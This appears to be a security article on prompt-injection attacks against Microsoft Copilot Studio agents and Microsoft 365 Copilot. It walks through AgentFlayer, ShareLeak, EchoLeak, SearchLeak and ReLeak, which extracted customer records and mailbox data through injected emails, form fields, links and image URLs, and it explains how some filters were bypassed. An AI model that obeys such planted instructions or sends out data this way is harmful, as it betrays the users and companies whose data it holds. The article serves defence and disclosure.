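An agent may do more harm once people forget about it. A published agent that nobody uses will still respond to anyone who finds it, and its tools still run with whatever access its maker has. The post also warns that makers copy MCP tools from one agent to another and leave them active when they are no longer needed. Pluto Security found that a new MCP connection allows all of the server's tools by default. The setting that asks the user before a tool runs, which Bargury criticised in 2024, still defaulted to "No".

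Microsoft advises checking the Power Platform inventory for unused agents, quarantining them during review, and removing tools that no longer have a purpose. For an agent still in use, correcting one setting may not be enough. If the maker of the help-desk agent adds a login but keeps the stored credentials, strangers lose access, while every employee who can open the agent can still query the customer tables with the maker's access.

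## How injected instructions make an agent leak data

An agent that reads an attacker's text can leak confidential data if it also has access to that data and a way to send it out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Makers provide the access when they connect files and databases to the agent. Generative orchestration makes the agent's means of sending data easier to abuse, because the same model reads an incoming message, chooses the tools and fills in their inputs.

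A maker can fix an email's recipient in a scripted topic, but under generative orchestration the model may choose both the recipient and the content at run time. Microsoft warned in a February 2026 post on common mistakes that an attacker could use indirect prompt injection to make such an agent send internal data outside the company. It also said that makers often add an email tool for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient field.

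The setting that makes an agent ask before it runs a tool was off by default in 2024 and still is, at least for new MCP connections. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that autonomous agents act without approval for each step. Microsoft recommends human approval in the February post but doesn't describe it as a default, although it marks other protections as "on by default".

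### AgentFlayer

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox and, without an employee having to start it, looked up each customer's earlier projects, worked out which consultant should handle the request, and emailed that consultant the background.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica agent that the company's researchers built to attack. Any email sent to the agent's inbox triggered it. The agent had a file showing which representative handled each account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. The researchers gave it detailed instructions and checked that it worked as intended.

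They then sent it emails from an outside address, as a stranger who had found the inbox could do:

1. The first email told the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and it did.
2. A slightly altered version asked for its tools. The reply listed the email and Salesforce tools, along with an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses behind the scenes.
3. The next email used the file name from the first reply and asked for the contents. The agent sent back the whole file, about ten rows. Zenity says it could have sent about 100 rows at once.
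4. The last email told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool. It sent dozens of them, as many as fitted in one message.

Nobody at the company would have had to click or approve anything. Event triggers run with the maker's credentials, so a stranger's email was enough to make the agent search Salesforce with an employee's access.

In its second article, Zenity Labs describes the last step as extracting the company's "entire CRM", its whole customer database. The researchers showed dozens of records from a test system. An attacker could presumably have gotten more by sending more emails, but the researchers don't report trying this. They also didn't attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had protections that the video didn't show.

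Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft therefore treated the attack as a fault in its product, even though a maker had chosen to let any email start the agent.

After Microsoft's fix, the original emails stopped working. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly improved the classifiers that recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching the agent. It says prompt injection is still possible, because an attacker can reword the instructions, translate them or hide them in a harmless subject. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* reaches the same conclusion, even though its author admits to being instinctively suspicious of security companies' reports. However, Zenity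 gives no example of a new injection that got past the fix.

Zenity also advises makers to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This works for an agent that handles mail from a few known suppliers, but not for one that handles a customer service inbox, which has to accept mail from strangers.

### ShareLeak

Seven months after that fix, researchers at Capsule Security got data out of a Copilot Studio agent through a flaw they called ShareLeak. The agent processed entries from a SharePoint form. The researchers typed instructions that looked like a system message into an ordinary field, such as "comments", and Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's own instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*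 (2026), the data could include names, addresses and phone numbers.

Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), states that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user. In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

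Some later accounts say that Microsoft's patch failed. Claw Times reports that it "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". The confusion probably comes from a VentureBeat headline that suggests the data leaked after the patch. The headline survives in diyhaven858's repost, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026).

The article under the headline gives a different order of events. Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, Microsoft confirmed it on December 5, and the patch followed on January 15, 2026. The sentence about data leaving "anyway" means that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing but didn't stop it. The article's recommended period for companies to check for signs of an attack runs from November 24 to January 15, the date of the patch. IT Brief Australia also reports that Capsule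 describes ShareLeak as patched. None of these accounts describes a successful test after January 15, so the reported leak almost certainly came before the patch.

Capsule sells software that checks what agents do, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing the flaw. It launched publicly on the day it published the research, and announced $7 million in funding. But Microsoft's patch and catalogue entry confirm that the flaw was real.

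### Classifiers and instructions

Copilot Studio turns on injection classifiers by default, for both the text that users type and the content that the agent reads. Zenity found that these classifiers make known attacks harder to repeat. They can still miss attacks, because an instruction meant for a machine can look just like one meant for a person.

In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the researchers' email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifiers let it through (Ravia, 2025). Companies can't block every email that asks someone to do something.

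ShareLeak also showed that the safety mechanisms could detect an attack without stopping the data from leaving. Adversa AI likewise says that Copilot Studio's shields "detected but did not block" leaks, though it cites independent research and may be repeating Capsule's result. Capsule also documented attacks that spread instructions over several harmless-looking messages, which a filter that examines each message separately can miss.

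Neither Zenity nor Capsule measured how often its attacks succeeded, and the models have changed since Zenity's test. In 2026 Pluto Security found that the default orchestration model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't exist in early 2025. A newer model may resist more injections, but the published attacks can't show how many more.

In the ninth scenario of its February post, Microsoft warns about agents that use generative orchestration without instructions from their maker. Little keeps such an agent to its purpose, so a user or malicious text can steer it more easily. Instructions are worth writing, but Zenity's replica and Tenable's travel agent both had them and still gave out customer records.

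### Human approval and limits on email

Approval protects data only if it comes from an employee who can see what the agent is about to send and to whom. If an attacker is chatting with a public agent, a confirmation box lets the attacker approve the action. When an email starts the agent, nobody is in the conversation to approve it.

After Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product, Salesforce recommended requiring approval for agents' actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent". This is a good argument against approving everything, but a company could require approval only for messages to outside addresses. Claw Times reports that Salesforce has since turned on confirmation by default for agents' email actions.

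Restricting who the email tool can write to is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Zenity's replica only needed to email the company's own representatives. If its maker had limited the tool to those recipients, the agent could still have obeyed the attacker's email, but it couldn't have sent the records to the attacker's address.

Administrators can restrict email tools by policy. Microsoft also provides searches for its Defender security software that find agents that let the model control email inputs or that send email to external mailboxes. But a policy that allows the email tool may not check what the tool sends. In Capsule's test, the company's data loss rules did not stop the message because the agent sent it through an authorised Outlook action.

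Even email that stays inside the company can leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how this could happen with Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, which could email its own user without approval. An injected instruction could make the agent include an external image in such an email. When the user opened the email, the request for the image could send the attacker a download link for one of the user's files.

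### Checks by an outside system

In September 2025 Microsoft began previewing a further defence, which lets a company connect Defender, another vendor's product or its own software to its agents. Before an agent runs a tool, Copilot Studio sends the planned action, the tool's inputs and the chat history to the connected system, which can block the action. This defence is well suited to stopping attacks like AgentFlayer, because the system may miss a cleverly worded email but still detect that the agent is about to send customer records to an unknown address.

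The outside system has one second to answer. If it doesn't, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft, which engineers call failing open. This keeps agents working when the system is slow or broken, but lets unchecked actions through during those periods. Microsoft's announcement still included this rule in November 2026, though the company may have changed the product without updating the announcement.

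Failing open is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but it is a poor choice for one that can email customer records, because a leak does much more harm than a late reply. An agent with that access also needs a restricted email tool, because the restriction still applies when the checker doesn't respond.

An administrator also has to set up the checks, and the company cannot choose which data Copilot Studio shares with the outside system. Microsoft warns that some providers may store or process that data in another region. Copilot Studio logs each exchange with the outside system, so administrators can look for attempted attacks afterwards.

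Security companies disagree about what a checker should examine. Capsule uses small language models to judge whether each tool call fits the agent's purpose. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, argues that judging intent "cannot always work" and prefers to monitor what the agent does. Both companies sell products based on their own approach. A checker can usually detect a leak by email from the recipient and contents, whatever the agent was trying to do.

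### Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has no maker whose access a stranger could borrow, but researchers have attacked it with injected instructions anyway.

Bargury's 2024 Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, show that a message from outside could take over the assistant's answer to a question the attacker had guessed in advance. In one example, an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, and the attacker's email supplies a false account number and controls which source Copilot cites. The company could lose money this way even if no data leaks.

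EchoLeak used an email to extract confidential information from Copilot. The email was long and covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it in response to many different questions. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and the user's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image. Microsoft had filters against this, but the researchers got past them by writing the image link in a form the filters missed and routing the request through a trusted Teams address.

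Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained instructions that Copilot's search ran as soon as the victim clicked. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address, which the browser loaded before Microsoft's filter took effect. Bing then passed the data to the attacker.

Varonis says Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10. Both can be right, because Microsoft publishes its severity label separately from the numerical score. TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10, which doesn't match Microsoft's score and is inconsistent with an attack that requires a click.

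*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more attacks, which the EchoLeak team, now at the security company Cato Networks, published on December 3, 2026. All three began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft stated in its documentation that the isolated environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic, but traffic still got out.

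The researchers know of no real ReLeak attacks, although a headline by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the researchers complain "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

| Attack | Entry point | What the user has to do | Microsoft's response |
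|---|---|---|---|
| Living off Microsoft Copilot (2024) | Email or Teams message | Ask a question the attacker has guessed | Said it was investigating |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email | Ask Copilot about a topic the email covers | Patched by June 2025 |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Link to a Microsoft site | Click the link | Patched by June 2026 |
| ReLeak (2026) | Email, which can stay unread | Make an ordinary Copilot request | Patched on September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 |

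EchoLeak and ReLeak work only if the victim uses Copilot, although researchers call them "zero-click" attacks. AgentFlayer didn't require the victim to use Copilot, because the attacker's email started the agent.

The leaks also need different fixes. EchoLeak and SearchLeak relied on mistakes in how Microsoft displayed images and links, which only Microsoft could correct. Ravia says no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. In AgentFlayer and ShareLeak, the agent sent the data through an email tool that was working as designed. Microsoft can't patch out an agent's ability to send email, but the agent's maker can limit whom it writes to.

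Microsoft 365 Copilot has only its user's permissions, so the damage depends on whose assistant an attacker takes over. An attack on a finance director could expose unpublished earnings, acquisition plans and salaries, and Varonis notes that even an ordinary mailbox may contain security codes and password reset links. A Copilot Studio agent with end-user credentials has the same weakness, because a hidden instruction in a shared document can make it leak data that the person using it has access to.
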